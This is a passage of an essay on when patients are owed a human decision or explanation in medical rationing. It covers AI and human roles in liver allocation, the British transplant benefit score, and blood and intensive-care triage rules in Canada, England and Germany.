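Some of their complaints also applied to human decision-makers. One person refused by a human wrote of being treated as "a number in an equation". Only about 2 percent of the comments concerned the lack of an explanation, although one person refused by the AI wrote, "I want a human to explain." The stories described the information the decision-maker had used, so some readers may have felt they already had an explanation.

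People may no longer prefer a human decision-maker if the machine is clearly better. In *Who should decide how limited healthcare resources are prioritized?*, Rolison, Gooding and colleagues (2024) asked people in the United Kingdom about waiting lists for non-emergency care such as physiotherapy. In one experiment, 300 people judged centres with star ratings for communication, emotional sensitivity, freedom from bias and freedom from error. Half judged centres run by staff, and the other half judged centres run by computer programs.

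When programs and staff had the same ratings, people found staff more appropriate, by 2.89 to 2.58 on a five-point scale. Even five stars for emotional sensitivity did not close the gap. But a program with four stars for avoiding errors and three for everything else scored about 3.00, slightly above staff with three stars throughout. In later experiments that compared programs with staff directly, better performance was again enough to make people favour the programs.

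Rolison and colleagues also cite contrary research by Longoni and colleagues (2019), in which people preferred a doctor's assessment even when they knew that a program performed better. Those who saw themselves as unlike other people resisted the program most, and resistance fell when the decision was about an average person. The liver survey's questions were about allocation in general, so its respondents might have been less willing to let AI decide their own cases. Real patients also have no star ratings to rely on.

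### What people want from an explanation

In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues studied computer decisions about loans, promotions, insurance, overbooked flights and frozen bank accounts. They interviewed 19 people and then ran online experiments with 325 and 65 more. In every hypothetical case, the decision went against the person. Each explanation gave the weight of each fact, the changes that would have altered the result, a similar past case, or statistics about people of the same age, sex or income.

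Explanation style affected people's sense of fairness mainly when they saw several styles side by side. When each person saw only one, differences between the types of decision hid any effect. A patient normally gets only one explanation, so the style of the hospital's letter may matter less to her sense of fairness than not getting the liver.

Several interviewees liked explanations that showed what a person could do differently, such as asking for a smaller loan. A liver patient can rarely use such advice. Others objected to using statistics about other people at all, which is similar to Susienka's complaint about getting a report instead of a judgment.

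For *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues held three-hour workshops in late 2019 with 60 people in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Moderators explained how AI works and then discussed its use in stroke diagnosis, hiring, credit and law enforcement. Participants thought AI was good at mechanical tasks but largely incapable of morally complex judgments. They also valued what the researchers call "negotiability", the ability to go beyond the formal criteria and work flexibly around a system.

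Negotiability is harder to defend on a waiting list, where other patients bear the cost, though exception scores offer a limited version of it.

Woodruff and colleagues also describe British research using citizens' juries, in which members of the public hear expert evidence before giving their views. The jurors put accuracy ahead of explanation in health care, but not in the other situations they considered. Their view on health care supports the ranking in the liver survey, and they had more time to think than the survey respondents.

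A written explanation can reassure patients without a conversation. *Organ Offer Review Cards* describes a prototype card about how a kidney team selects organs. Of the people asked, 88.2 percent said the card increased their belief that the team was acting in their interest. That is good if the belief is correct, but a hospital that served its patients badly could hand out a similar card.

*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three studies, with 1,153 participants, that found little sign of explanations shifting blame onto the AI. Lima and colleagues had raised this concern in 2022. Adding a simple explanation did not change how much participants blamed the AI, its developers or its users. When the explanation revealed discrimination by race or sex, participants blamed the developers and users more, but not the AI. An explanation may therefore help people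 hold humans responsible if it reveals something they can object to.

### What transplant patients say

Few of the people in these experiments were waiting for an organ. Researchers have more recently asked patients, though much of this work concerns AI in medicine generally rather than the ranking of candidates. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a 2026 position paper from the European Society for Organ Transplantation, cites studies in which British transplant recipients were open to AI but wary of using it unsupervised for high-stakes tasks. The recipients wanted clinicians to remain clearly responsible.

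The European Patients' Forum's *AI Survey Report 2026* also found that patients supported AI when it came with strong human oversight. The Forum, an alliance of patients' groups, was already campaigning for such oversight. Members of the American public whom Keswani and colleagues interviewed about kidney allocation mostly wanted the same thing.

Recipients are also the people the system worked for. A patient who is still waiting, or the family of one who died, might have more questions and less reason to trust the answers. In April 2026, the Paris Translational Research Center for Organ Transplantation began a survey, *Perceptions of Kidney Transplant Recipients Regarding the Role of Artificial Intelligence*, that aims to reach 1,000 people in France and the United States. Its respondents are also recipients, and it covers AI that predicts whether a transplanted kidney will fail, not AI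 that decides who should get one.

Many patients know little about AI in transplant medicine. In *Assessing knowledge and perception of artificial intelligence in solid organ transplantation*, a French survey, 218 patients rated their knowledge of AI at 2.4 out of 10 on average, and only 20 knew that transplant medicine used it. If most patients know this little, their stated preferences may change once someone explains what the AI would do.

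The liver survey has similar limits. Its sample was small, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points, and the researchers describe the answers as relatively intuitive. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* reports the same preferences about who should get priority, but its data apparently come from the same 172 people, so it does not independently confirm the survey's findings.

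Most of these experiments also took place before the public had used conversational AI. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues note that experience with ChatGPT could make people more or less willing to accept AI in liver allocation. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to allocate livers, its answers were inconsistent and sometimes contradictory.

### If most people would accept a machine

Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues think AI in liver allocation would have "democratic legitimacy" if better surveys confirmed that about 70 percent of the public accepted it. That level of support would be a reason for the OPTN to consider such a system, but 172 people answering a survey have not authorized its use. The patients who met in Dallas to discuss the kidney proposal could hear one another's objections and get the proposal changed, which survey respondents cannot do.

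Even real public approval might not settle what the other 30 percent are owed, because rights often protect people in the minority. If 70 percent of defendants were happy to stand trial without a lawyer, the rest would still be entitled to one. Similarly, if Susienka is right that a machine's decision can wrong a patient, other patients cannot waive that patient's complaint.

The comparison with defendants fails because giving one defendant a lawyer has little effect on other trials, while everyone on a waiting list shares one ranking. If the minority who want a human decision could insist that surgeons produce the ranking, they would in effect have a veto over everyone else's treatment.

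A human explanation doesn't raise this problem, because a hospital can arrange a conversation for patients who want one and send a letter to those who would rather read it alone. So the minority has a fairly strong claim to have a person explain the decision and answer for it, but a much weaker claim to have a person rank the whole list.

### If most people want a human

People are not owed something just because most of them want it. Most respondents in the liver survey would have given priority to patients who had drunk less alcohol in the past. Their preference does not show that this rule would be fair to the woman with cirrhosis if she used to drink.

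Feeling disrespected is also uncertain evidence of having been disrespected. Participants in the study by Formosa and colleagues felt less respected when a decision-maker refused them a kidney or ventilator than when the same kind of decision-maker gave them one. A patient who feels insulted may have good reason to, or she may mainly be reacting to terrible news.

People may also hold a preference because they misunderstand the facts. *Fairness Perceptions in Regression-based Predictive Models* (2025) examines how the public judges the fairness of a prediction tool for kidney offers. It defends the tool's different results for younger and older patients as clinically justified, and advises UNOS, the organization responsible for the tool, to explain this better to the public. That advice makes sense if people don't know that age affects survival, but Clive Grawe, the engineer who objected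 to the 2007 kidney proposal, understood the effect of age and still thought the rule unfair. An institution can't distinguish his objection from a misunderstanding by counting answers, so it also has to ask people for their reasons.

Still, preferences can help determine what respect requires, because respect depends partly on what people take an action to mean. Most people would find it callous to tell a family by text message that someone has died, even though nothing in the technology makes it cruel. A hospital that knows how people would take such a message and sends one anyway shows the family little care. The same may be true of an automated message telling a patient that she will not get a liver.

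On this argument, the public's fear of dehumanization is evidence of what hospitals owe patients now, though the duty could weaken if people came to see such messages as normal. The argument supports having a human explain the decision more than having a human rank the patients, because the patient deals directly with whoever gives her the news and never sees the match run.

The public's preferences also matter because the public donates the organs. In the earlier invented example, AI saved 20 lives among 1,000 recipients. Suppose 30 percent of patients who don't get an organ die within the year, compared with 8 percent of those who get one through the AI system. Each lost organ then adds 0.22 deaths on average, so losing about 91 organs, or 9 percent, would cancel the benefit.

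In the liver survey, 10.5 percent said they would be less likely to donate. The researchers note that many of them might still donate and that some might never have donated anyway. But the risk of losing donors gives a network a practical reason to keep a human involved, even if no patient has a right to one. The same reason would justify a human reviewer who reassured donors but never changed a ranking, and that reviewer would not help the woman with cirrhosis.

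## Organ transplants: which decisions call for a human explanation

For human reviewers to help patients and not only reassure donors, hospitals have to assign them to the decisions where patients need them. The strength of a patient's claim to a human explanation depends on whether a hospital is deciding to list her, a computer is ranking her, or a surgeon is considering an organ offer for her.

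### Five features of a decision

As Susienka's argument suggests, a patient has more reason to expect an explanation from a doctor who already looks after her than from the staff who run a national list.

Whether a decision calls for a human explanation also depends on how much discretion the doctor had. Anyone who understands a published rule can explain a result it settles, but a doctor who weighed factors that no rule settles must say what they were and defend them himself. He may be partly wrong about his own reasons, but the patient can still hold him to what he says.

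Time pressure limits what anyone can explain before a decision much more than what they can explain afterwards. A surgeon who has to answer an organ offer within the hour can still talk to the patient the next day.

An explanation is also worth more to a patient who can use it to correct a test result, meet a requirement or appeal. Rubel and colleagues argue that a patient may want to understand even a decision she can't change, but a short, accurate explanation may be enough in that case.

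Finally, the patient has to be able to receive the explanation. Liver failure can cause confusion, some candidates are small children, and the most urgent candidates may be unconscious. Relatives can ask for an explanation on their behalf. Other patients could understand an explanation but would rather not have one.

### Listing

All five features usually favour a human explanation when a hospital decides whether to put a patient on the transplant waiting list. She has met the team, the team has days or weeks to decide, and she is often well enough to talk. If the team refuses her because of unfinished tests or recent drinking, she may be able to change the result.

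The team also has discretion, even where national criteria exist. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Liver Transplantation* (2026) sets out the current British criteria, in effect since 17 March 2026. *The UK National Appeals Panel Safely Extends Access to Liver Transplantation* (Hakeem, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a panel that has reviewed cases outside the standard criteria since 2011. The panel can approve a patient who has a better than 50 percent chance of living five years after a transplant with an acceptable quality of life. The patient must also either face more than a 9 percent risk of dying of liver disease within a year, or have a poor quality of life that only a transplant is likely to improve. Other transplant centres vote on the case, and four votes are enough for approval.

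The decision is less mechanical than these percentages make it look, because each hospital estimates its own patient's chances and no blood test can determine whether a quality of life is acceptable.

Because a hospital submits the appeal, the patient needs a doctor who will argue for her. If her own doctors think she should not have a transplant, the panel is little use to her. Her best hope is then a second opinion elsewhere, and for that she needs to know exactly why her doctors refused.

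Discretion also leaves room for prejudice, which a doctor can hide behind a courteous explanation. Hospitals therefore need to record the reasons for refusals and compare them across patients. Even this comparison would miss people whose local doctors never referred them to a transplant centre, because they have no refusal to ask about.

### How the British benefit score works

The ranking stage is very different. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* explains that in 2018 the agency, which runs the British waiting lists, began matching livers to adults nationally instead of regionally. It also introduced the Transplant Benefit Score:

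Benefit score = expected days alive in the next five years with this liver − expected days alive in the next five years without a transplant

"Expected" here means an average over the possible outcomes. A patient with an even chance of dying after exactly one year or living past five has an expected survival of three years within the five-year period.

According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the benefit score uses 16 facts about the patient and six about the donor. Those about the patient include age, blood test results, type of liver disease and previous abdominal surgery. Those about the donor include age, diabetes and cause of death. A patient can work out her MELD score from her own test results, but her benefit score changes with every donor.

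The patient with the highest benefit score does not always get the first offer. The most urgent patients come first, followed by some smaller groups, including children with a rare liver cancer. For most of the remaining adults, the computer leaves out anyone whose weight differs from the donor's by more than 20 kilograms and ranks the rest by score.

At this stage the computer also runs a lottery, with a 10 percent chance of selecting a separate list for patients with "variant syndromes". These patients need a transplant for reasons the main score does not capture well, such as unbearable itching, and the computer ranks them by waiting time. If the lottery does not select this list, staff can tell a patient on it exactly why she did not get the liver, but the reason is a random draw unrelated to her.

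### Why a young patient can rank low

Suppose Hannah, 28, and Peter, 64, both match the same donor. To keep the sums simple, suppose also that doctors know how long each would live.

| | Hannah, 28 | Peter, 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 2.5 years | 0.75 years |
| Survival with a transplant | 40 years | 15 years |
| Years gained over a lifetime | 37.5 | 14.25 |
| Years gained within the five-year limit | 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 | 5 − 0.75 = 4.25 |

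Hannah would gain more than twice as many years as Peter, but he ranks first. The limit counts only five of her 40 years after a transplant, while subtracting every year she could survive without one.

Raising the limit to ten years would not help Hannah, because both patients would gain five more years and Peter would stay 1.75 years ahead. She would overtake him only if the scheme counted more than 16.75 years. With real patients the change would be more gradual, because some older recipients would die between the fifth year and the tenth.

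The designers had a practical reason for choosing five years. Longer-term data were not available when the scheme began, as seven patient groups note in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). PSC Support is a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis (PSC), a disease that scars the bile ducts and often appears in early adulthood. The groups argue that the limit underestimates the benefit to younger people and that enough data now exist to look beyond five years.

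A moral argument also supports putting Peter first. If he gets this liver and Hannah gets one next year, both live. If she goes first, he may well die before another suitable liver arrives. But this argument depends on Hannah's turn coming. If another patient like Peter joins the list every month, she could keep waiting until she is nearly as ill as he was.

### What the modelling found

The patient groups cite a 2024 modelling study in *The Lancet Healthy Longevity*. The researchers used the ages and blood test results of people assessed at the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh between 2002 and 2023. Of these, 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough to qualify for the British waiting list. The researchers filled in the other inputs with realistic invented data and calculated benefit scores.

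| Median | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Benefit score | 706 | 1,317 |

The two age groups were about equally ill by the British, European and American severity scores, but the older group's median benefit score was nearly twice as high. Some patients over 60 could reach a score likely to bring an offer before they were ill enough to join the list, while many younger patients had to be severely ill to reach one.

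Five years is about 1,826 days, so the typical patient in each group was close to the maximum survival the scheme could count after a transplant. The difference came almost entirely from the prediction of how long patients would live without one.

Fairness to younger patients therefore depends partly on whether that prediction is right. If older people do die much sooner than younger people with similar blood tests, putting them first favours the most urgent cases. But the researchers warned that limited follow-up and biases in waiting-list data could make the predictions inaccurate. For example, if hospitals quickly gave transplants to the sickest young patients, the records of those who kept waiting would make waiting look safer than it was.

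The study modelled scores, not the offers patients received, and used patients from only one unit. Its results are still a good reason to check how the scheme treats age. The American and continental European systems used for comparison did not give priority by age.

Some evidence also supports the scheme. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* reports that deaths on the waiting list fell during the scheme's first two years, and that survival after transplantation did not get worse. Survival measured from the day of listing improved. Death rates also became more equal across age groups, so some older patients had probably been doing badly under the previous system. However, national matching and the benefit score were introduced together, so comparing results from before and after 2018 can't separate their effects.

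Patients also lose quality of life while they wait. One patient, who waited more than three years for a transplant and received it at 39, was too ill to work after two years: "I wasn't living; I was existing." The benefit score counts such a year as a full year of life and subtracts it from the benefit of a transplant. The patient groups want the scheme to consider quality of life, though they admit it is hard to compare across diseases.

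### Asking why no offer came

Patients did get some general information. When the scheme began, the charity PSC Support told people on the waiting list to expect a letter explaining it. Another charity, the British Liver Trust, also describes the score for patients. A general explanation could tell Hannah that the scheme favours those who will benefit most, but this would probably make her ranking more puzzling, since she stands to gain decades of life.

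The testimonies the patient groups collected do not record what staff told anyone who asked why no offer had come. One patient described phoning transplant coordinators in Edinburgh and a consultant in Glasgow, desperate for help. Another, who needed a transplant because of constant itching, knew that being on the variant syndrome list meant a longer wait and that having blood group B negative made it longer still. So at least some patients understood the main reasons for their wait.

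Many patients apparently could not understand or query their priority. PSC Support's *NLOS*, the charity's September 2025 response to an official review of the scheme, describes their "huge anxiety and frustration". Patient groups also complained that it was unclear how much each factor counted towards the score.

It is unclear who could have given Hannah a full answer. Her consultant knows her illness, but may not know how much her age lowered her score for a particular donor. The statisticians who maintain the score could work that out, but they have never met her. The committee that advises on the policy could defend the five-year limit, but would not normally talk to individual patients. A conversation with her consultant would satisfy her only if somebody first gave him the figures and the reasons for the limit.

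Hannah's consultant could at least check her data. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Compliance with Sequential Data Collection Submission* (2025) notes that hospitals must send regular updates so that the computer can rank patients by their latest condition. If Hannah's hospital has not sent her recent blood tests, she may rank too low for a reason he can find and correct.

### What has changed

NHS Blood and Transplant has adjusted the score several times. It updated the underlying estimates on 4 October 2022, and on 23 May 2023 it stopped counting inpatient status for patients without liver cancer. The October 2025 policy still lists inpatient status as a factor without mentioning this change, so an inpatient without liver cancer who reads it may think that being in hospital raises her score.

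The agency also changed the score to correct an unintended effect on patients with liver cancer. In April 2025 the patient groups were still asking whether that correction had worked.

By then a full review was under way. British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025) had invited patients to contribute in March, and PSC Support's *NLOS* (2025) invited them to hear the draft recommendations at online meetings on 23 September. According to PSC Support's response, the draft recommended that the scheme:

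- stop using age as an unadjusted factor
- base priority on need, measured by more than the risk of death
- introduce an appeals process for patients' priority
- provide a tool for calculating priority scores.

PSC Support thinks an appeals process can work only if patients can see and understand their scores. That seems right, because Hannah can't argue that her score is wrong if she doesn't know what it is. The charity also complained that changes agreed more than five years earlier had still not been made. This matters for anyone who relies on institutions to justify their rules, because a process for revising rules does little for patients if nobody makes the revisions.

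The review has since finished. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe co-authored the modelling on age. The final recommendations may differ from the draft that PSC Support quoted.

In July 2026 the agency's website still described the benefit score as the way it matches livers to adults. The most recent allocation policy, in force since October 2025, still counts age. So the redesign had apparently not taken effect by then, and someone in Hannah's position would still be ranked in much the same way.

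### When her own hospital chooses

The benefit score ranks patients only for livers from donors whom doctors declared dead by brain-stem criteria. When a donor dies after the heart stops, the liver goes first to the transplant hospital for that area, which can choose any suitable patient on its own list. According to NHS Blood and Transplant, these livers have about twice the usual risk of failing.

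PSC Support says this arrangement has been a lifeline for some of its members, because doctors could help patients who were still waiting under the national score. It wants hospitals to keep this freedom until a new system has proved fair.

Suppose Hannah's surgeon gives one of these livers to another patient at the same hospital. He is still ranking patients, but he knows her, has duties to her and is using his own judgment, so she has a strong claim to hear from him why he chose someone else.

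The surgeon cannot tell the patient everything, because the other patient is entitled to privacy. He owed both patients the same duties, and he may have favoured the one he knew better. Susienka's demand for individual attention is easier to meet within one hospital than across a national list, but the hospital still needs a way to check that its surgeons' choices are fair.

### Accepting an offer

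When the national scheme offers a liver for Hannah, the hospital has 45 minutes to reply. NHS Blood and Transplant makes the surgeon responsible for deciding, and he has to compare the risks of this liver with the risk of waiting for a better one. If he refuses it, the agency offers it to someone else. Once the teams of seven named patients have refused a liver because of its quality or the donor's condition, the agency offers it to all the hospitals at once.

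Forty-five minutes leaves little time for a careful conversation, but the surgeon can have one with Hannah much earlier. British policy already requires hospitals to discuss the risks of different kinds of donor with patients and obtain appropriate consent. In that discussion, he and Hannah could agree which livers he would turn down for her. At later appointments, he could tell her which ones he had refused and why.

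Hospitals already review some refusals among themselves. Manas's bulletin mentions a standard framework for meetings about declined organs and a scheme for reviewing offers, which the agency hopes to extend to more kinds of refusal. These reviews could reveal a surgeon who is too cautious, but they would help Hannah more if somebody also told her about refusals that affected her.

| | Listing | National ranking | Accepting an offer |
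|---|---|---|---|
| Does the patient know who decides? | Usually | No | Often, though the surgeon on duty may be a stranger |
| How much discretion is there? | A good deal | Little in her own case, but a great deal in writing the rule | A good deal |
| How much time is there? | Usually days or weeks | Very little once a liver is available, but years to write the rule | 45 minutes in the United Kingdom |
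| Can she use the explanation? | Often | She can correct her data, or appeal if the system allows it | Too late for that liver, but she can discuss future offers |
| Can she receive it? | Usually | Usually, but only if somebody tells her | Usually afterwards |

### Whether ranking or listing needs more explanation

Some transplant ethicists think ranking patients for an organ calls for a more explainable model than deciding whether to accept an offered organ, even if the explainable model is less accurate. When a surgeon considers an offer for a patient, the surgeon is trying to do what is best for her, and she can consent to the use of an opaque model that predicts how she would do. A ranking also affects other patients, and she cannot consent for them.

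A calculator called iChoose Kidney estimates a patient's risk of dying on dialysis and after a transplant, to help her and her doctor choose between them. She can ignore the estimate if she finds it unconvincing, but she couldn't if a transplant network used the same kind of estimate to rank her against other patients.

These ethicists also point out that explaining each prediction separately does not explain a ranking. Even if Hannah knows which facts produced her score of 706, she needs an account of the whole allocation to understand why the scheme compares patients over five years, or why a liver went to someone outside the main ranking.

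Their argument about which kind of model a network should use is persuasive, but it doesn't follow that patients most need a human at the ranking stage. A network can explain its ranking by publishing the rule, giving each patient their score and testing the results for unfairness. Software could do much of this, as long as someone is available to defend the rule and correct mistakes.

The case for a human who both decides and explains is strongest at the listing stage. Publishing a rule achieves much less there, because the decision depends on a doctor's judgment of the individual patient. The patient needs to be able to question that judgment with a doctor who can change it. If a hospital let a model refuse her and asked a coordinator to pass on the result, she would lose a conversation that could have affected the outcome.

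The ethicists' view of offers also needs a qualification, because consenting to an opaque model does little to protect Hannah if every hospital uses one and nobody tells her which organs it led her surgeon to refuse. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation* suggests that AI could guide decisions about accepting organs, but says it should support human expertise, not replace it. A surgeon who uses such a tool should still be able to say why he followed its advice.

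### Predicting who will take their medication

The difference between listing and ranking matters even more when hospitals predict how patients will behave. Most transplant recipients must take drugs for life to stop their immune system from attacking the new organ. In *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* (2025), Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues consider whether patients should get lower priority if they are likely to stop taking these drugs or to drink heavily.

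The argument for considering whether patients skip their medication is that transplanted organs fail sooner in those who stop taking it. If a network may count a heart condition because it shortens survival after a transplant, it is not obvious why it should ignore a habit that does the same. Another patient may die because the liver went to someone who did not look after it.

A lot depends on how accurate the predictions are. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 recipients would stop taking their drugs, and a model flags 70 of them but also wrongly flags 15 percent of the other 900, or 135 people. If the network moved all 205 flagged patients down the list, about two-thirds of them would lose priority because of a wrong prediction.

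The model may also treat the effects of poverty as signs of unreliability. A patient might miss appointments because she lives far from the hospital or can't get time off work. If patients like her often lost their transplants in the records used to train the model, it could lower her priority because those patients did not get enough help.

Rubel and colleagues' point about judging people on things they are responsible for also applies to predictions about whether a patient will keep taking her drugs. A patient who hears that she will probably stop has good reason to want to know who thinks so and why. Susienka objects to getting a report on similar people instead of a judgment. That objection is more convincing here than for a medical prognosis, because whether the patient keeps taking her drugs depends partly on her own decisions.

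At the listing stage, a doctor who sees the prediction can ask why the patient missed appointments. If she had no transport, the hospital may be able to arrange some. The hospital can also offer reminders, simpler prescriptions or treatment for depression. The prediction then helps the hospital decide what support she needs, and it may turn out wrong because she got that support.

If the network puts the same prediction into a national score, her rank falls without anyone asking her. She can't easily disprove the prediction, because it is about things she has not yet done. She could promise to take her medication, but it would take a doctor rather than a formula to accept that promise and judge whether she means it. He may misjudge her, but he can check over the following months whether she keeps her word.

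## Blood shortages and intensive care: explanation when minutes count

A surgeon who turns down a liver can tell the patient why at her next appointment. A patient who is bleeding heavily may be unconscious and may not live another hour. Time and the patient's ability to listen are two of the five features that affect how strongly a decision calls for a human explanation, and severe bleeding can take away both almost at once.

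By one definition, bleeding is massive when a patient needs four or more units of red blood cells within an hour. Such patients can use up to a quarter of a country's blood, according to a Canadian estimate, so a hospital may be unable to treat them all in a severe shortage. *Prevalence of Futility Protocols for Severely Bleeding Trauma Patients* notes that in the United States, treating one badly injured patient has sometimes left less blood for another.

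### Two plans for running out of blood

Canada's National Advisory Committee on Blood and Blood Products set out its rationing plan in *Emergency framework for rationing of blood for massively bleeding patients* (2012). The plan applies when the country has less than 48 hours' supply of red cells and cannot avert the shortage by collecting more blood or postponing operations. England's National Blood Transfusion Committee adapted it in 2020 in response to COVID-19. The revised version is *Guidance and Triage Tool for the Rationing of Blood* (2021).

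| | Canada | England |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A triage team that does not treat the patient, led by an experienced doctor with the final say | The hospital's triage team or, if it has none, senior managers and experienced doctors who are not treating the patient |
| Who goes without | Patients with listed conditions that make survival unlikely, or with an unlisted cause of bleeding and a risk of death above 80 percent | Much the same |
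| Choosing between two eligible patients | The youngest first, then the one whose bleeding doctors are likeliest to stop, then whoever came first | "Maximisation of benefits" and "fair allocation of resources", with no further order |
| Review | Every day and every ten units | Every 24 hours and every eight units |
| Record | The phase of the shortage, the decision, the reason for any exclusion, the time of the next review and a number to call if the patient changes | All decisions, in the patient's notes, in real time |
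| Who tells the family | Somebody must, but the framework names nobody | Decisions should involve the patient and, if appropriate, her carers, but the tool names nobody to tell them |
| Appeal | None | None mentioned |

The English tool is inconsistent about who is responsible. It gives the triage team's leader "final responsibility, authority, and accountability over clinical decisions", but a notice on every page makes treatment decisions the responsibility of the treating clinician. If a family wanted someone to answer for a decision, each doctor could say the other was responsible.

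Both plans are public, which meets one of Daniels and Sabin's conditions for fair rationing. Canada's plan deliberately fails their condition on appeals, because its drafters thought decisions made within minutes had to be final. The drafters consulted the public widely but had no patient representatives in their working group. They rated the evidence for every exclusion specific to a type of bleeding at the lowest grade on the scale they used.

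Canada has apparently never had to activate the national framework, so nobody knows how well it would work in a real shortage. Hospitals still base their plans on it. Transfusion Ontario's *Developing a Corporate Hospital Emergency Blood Management Plan (HEBMP)* (2026) follows the framework and requires a designated triage team.

### Two patients and six units

Suppose a Canadian hospital has six units of suitable red cells left and expects more in the morning. A 52-year-old woman with cirrhosis arrives vomiting blood from swollen veins in her esophagus. She is awake and frightened. Ten minutes later, an ambulance brings in a 35-year-old motorcyclist who is unconscious and has a torn spleen. Each needs at least six units, and splitting the supply would probably save neither.

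1. The doctors treating them contact the triage team, which meets away from the bedside. They give the patients' ages, injuries and test results, but not their names.
2. The team checks whether the framework excludes the motorcyclist. It excludes people with his kind of injury if they have the lowest possible score for consciousness, 3 out of 15, for reasons that doctors can't reverse. He scores 6, and a scan shows no severe brain injury, so he is eligible.
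3. The team checks the woman. The framework excludes patients with cirrhosis and this kind of bleeding if their MELD score is above 18, unless they are on the transplant list. Her score is 22, but she is on the list, so she is eligible too.
4. The team has to choose between them. The first tie-break is "youngest patients first i.e. pediatric patients first". If this covers adults, the man gets the blood. If it only covers children, the team must ask whose bleeding doctors are likelier to stop. Surgeons can remove his spleen, and the team thinks her veins will be harder to treat, so he gets the blood on either reading.
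5. The woman's doctor tries to close the veins through an endoscope and gives her drugs that help blood to clot. The team must reassess her within 24 hours, and her doctor can ask it to do so sooner if she improves.
6. The team also reassesses the man. If his organs are failing badly, he still needs a lot of blood and nobody can see a way to stop the bleeding, he moves to palliative care.

The woman was eligible for blood only because a transplant hospital had put her on its list. If the hospital had refused to list her because her tests were unfinished, she would also have lost her claim to blood in a shortage, and a doctor explaining the refusal would probably not have thought to mention this loss.

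The wording of the tie-break matters too. If doctors had been equally likely to stop either patient's bleeding, the man would have had priority under the first reading, but the woman would have had priority under the second because she arrived first. A computer could apply either reading instantly, but somebody still has to choose one and defend the choice, preferably before a shortage.

The table shows what the hospital could explain to whom.

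| | Beforehand | At the time | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The woman | How a shortage could affect someone with her illness | That there is blood for one patient and it has gone to another, what her doctor is trying instead, and when the team will look at her case again | The full reasons, if she survives |
| The motorcyclist | Only what the public hears | Nothing | That there was a shortage and how the team chose, if he survives and wants to know |
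| Their relatives | Only what the public hears, unless a patient is already seriously ill | A short account, if they are there | The reasons, the record and a chance to question the triage leader |
| The public | The criteria and the arguments for them | That there is a shortage | How many patients went without, and whether the rule put any group at a disadvantage |

Canadian doctors already have to explain some of this in advance. During a severe shortage, the framework requires them to warn patients on heart or heart-lung support whose other organs are failing, or those patients' families, that the patients may not get blood if they bleed massively. Transplants from dead donors can go ahead only if the recipient accepts that she may not get blood.

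Doctors can have longer conversations with people who are already ill, but rarely do. Giesecke, in *Intensivmediziner*, reports on a German campaign for doctors to discuss intensive care with patients before an emergency. These talks often take an hour or more, and many places lack the staff for them. They are about what the patient wants. A doctor could also use one to explain what happens when there is not enough for everyone, but this would not reach a healthy motorcyclist, who would never have had such a talk.

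### Why the triage officer does not treat the patient

Hospitals faced the same problem with ventilators in 2020, and many American plans assigned the ranking of patients to a triage officer or committee not involved in their care. The University of Pittsburgh's model policy did this to keep decisions objective, avoid conflicting loyalties and spare the treating doctors distress. A doctor who ranked his own patient against a stranger would have to advocate for that patient while also judging who should get the ventilator.

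This separation is a problem for anyone who thinks the decision-maker should explain the decision. The triage leader made it without knowing the woman, because the Canadian framework is designed to keep her identity from him, and the doctor who knows her did not decide. Susienka wants somebody to understand what the decision means for this patient's life. A team that knows only her age, blood pressure and liver tests understands very little about that. But it also cannot favour her for her church work, as a member of Seattle's dialysis committee once favoured a candidate.

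Robert Truog, Christine Mitchell and George Daley wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2020 that the committee should tell the family itself. They worried that a treating doctor who wanted to comfort relatives would tell them that a ventilator could not have helped, when another patient had needed it. The decision-maker is less tempted to replace the true reason with a kinder one, and this argument for hearing from the decision-maker does not depend on respect or moral weight.

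However, a triage leader who is talking to one family is not available for the next decision, and a stranger is poorly placed to comfort a dying woman. The Pittsburgh policy let the triage officer and the treating doctor agree on which of them would speak to the family, or do it together. When blood is short, it seems best for the woman's own doctor to tell her at once and for the triage leader to answer for the decision later. Her doctor would be relaying someone else's decision, but he could also truthfully tell her that he had asked for the blood, which no member of the triage team could do.

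### Germany's triage statute

In December 2022, Germany added section 5c to its Infection Protection Act to cover shortages of intensive care caused at least partly by an infectious disease. Two specialists with several years' experience of intensive care had to assess the patients independently and agree on how to rank them. If they disagreed, a third specialist joined them and the majority decided (Alpmann Schmidt, *Triage-Regelungen verfassungswidrig*, 2026).

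The doctors could consider only a patient's current and short-term chance of survival. According to the wording printed in the Deutsche Apotheker Zeitung, they could not consider disability, age, longer-term life expectancy, frailty or quality of life unless these affected that chance. The law did not cover blood, but a similar rule for blood would forbid Canada's preference for the youngest.

Parliament passed the law because the Federal Constitutional Court had ruled in 2021 that the legislature must protect disabled people when intensive care was scarce. The law also forbade doctors to take a bed or ventilator from one patient and give it to another. A critic on Verfassungsblog (2025), a legal forum, argued that this ban made the other rules practically irrelevant, because patients seldom compete for a free bed at the same moment and the law protected whoever already had one.

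Section 5c came close to giving patients a right to a human decision, since it required two doctors to assess each patient. It also required hospitals to document these decisions and report them to the authorities, which is different from explaining them to the patient or her family.

Doctors challenged the law, and in a decision published on 4 November 2025 the court declared it void. Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025) sets out the reasoning. The law restricted doctors' freedom to choose and carry out treatment, which is part of their constitutional freedom of occupation. Only a valid law may restrict that freedom, and the court found that the federal parliament had no power to pass this one. Parliament's power over infectious diseases covers measures to prevent or contain them, while section 5c dealt with the shortages they cause. Two of the eight judges dissented.

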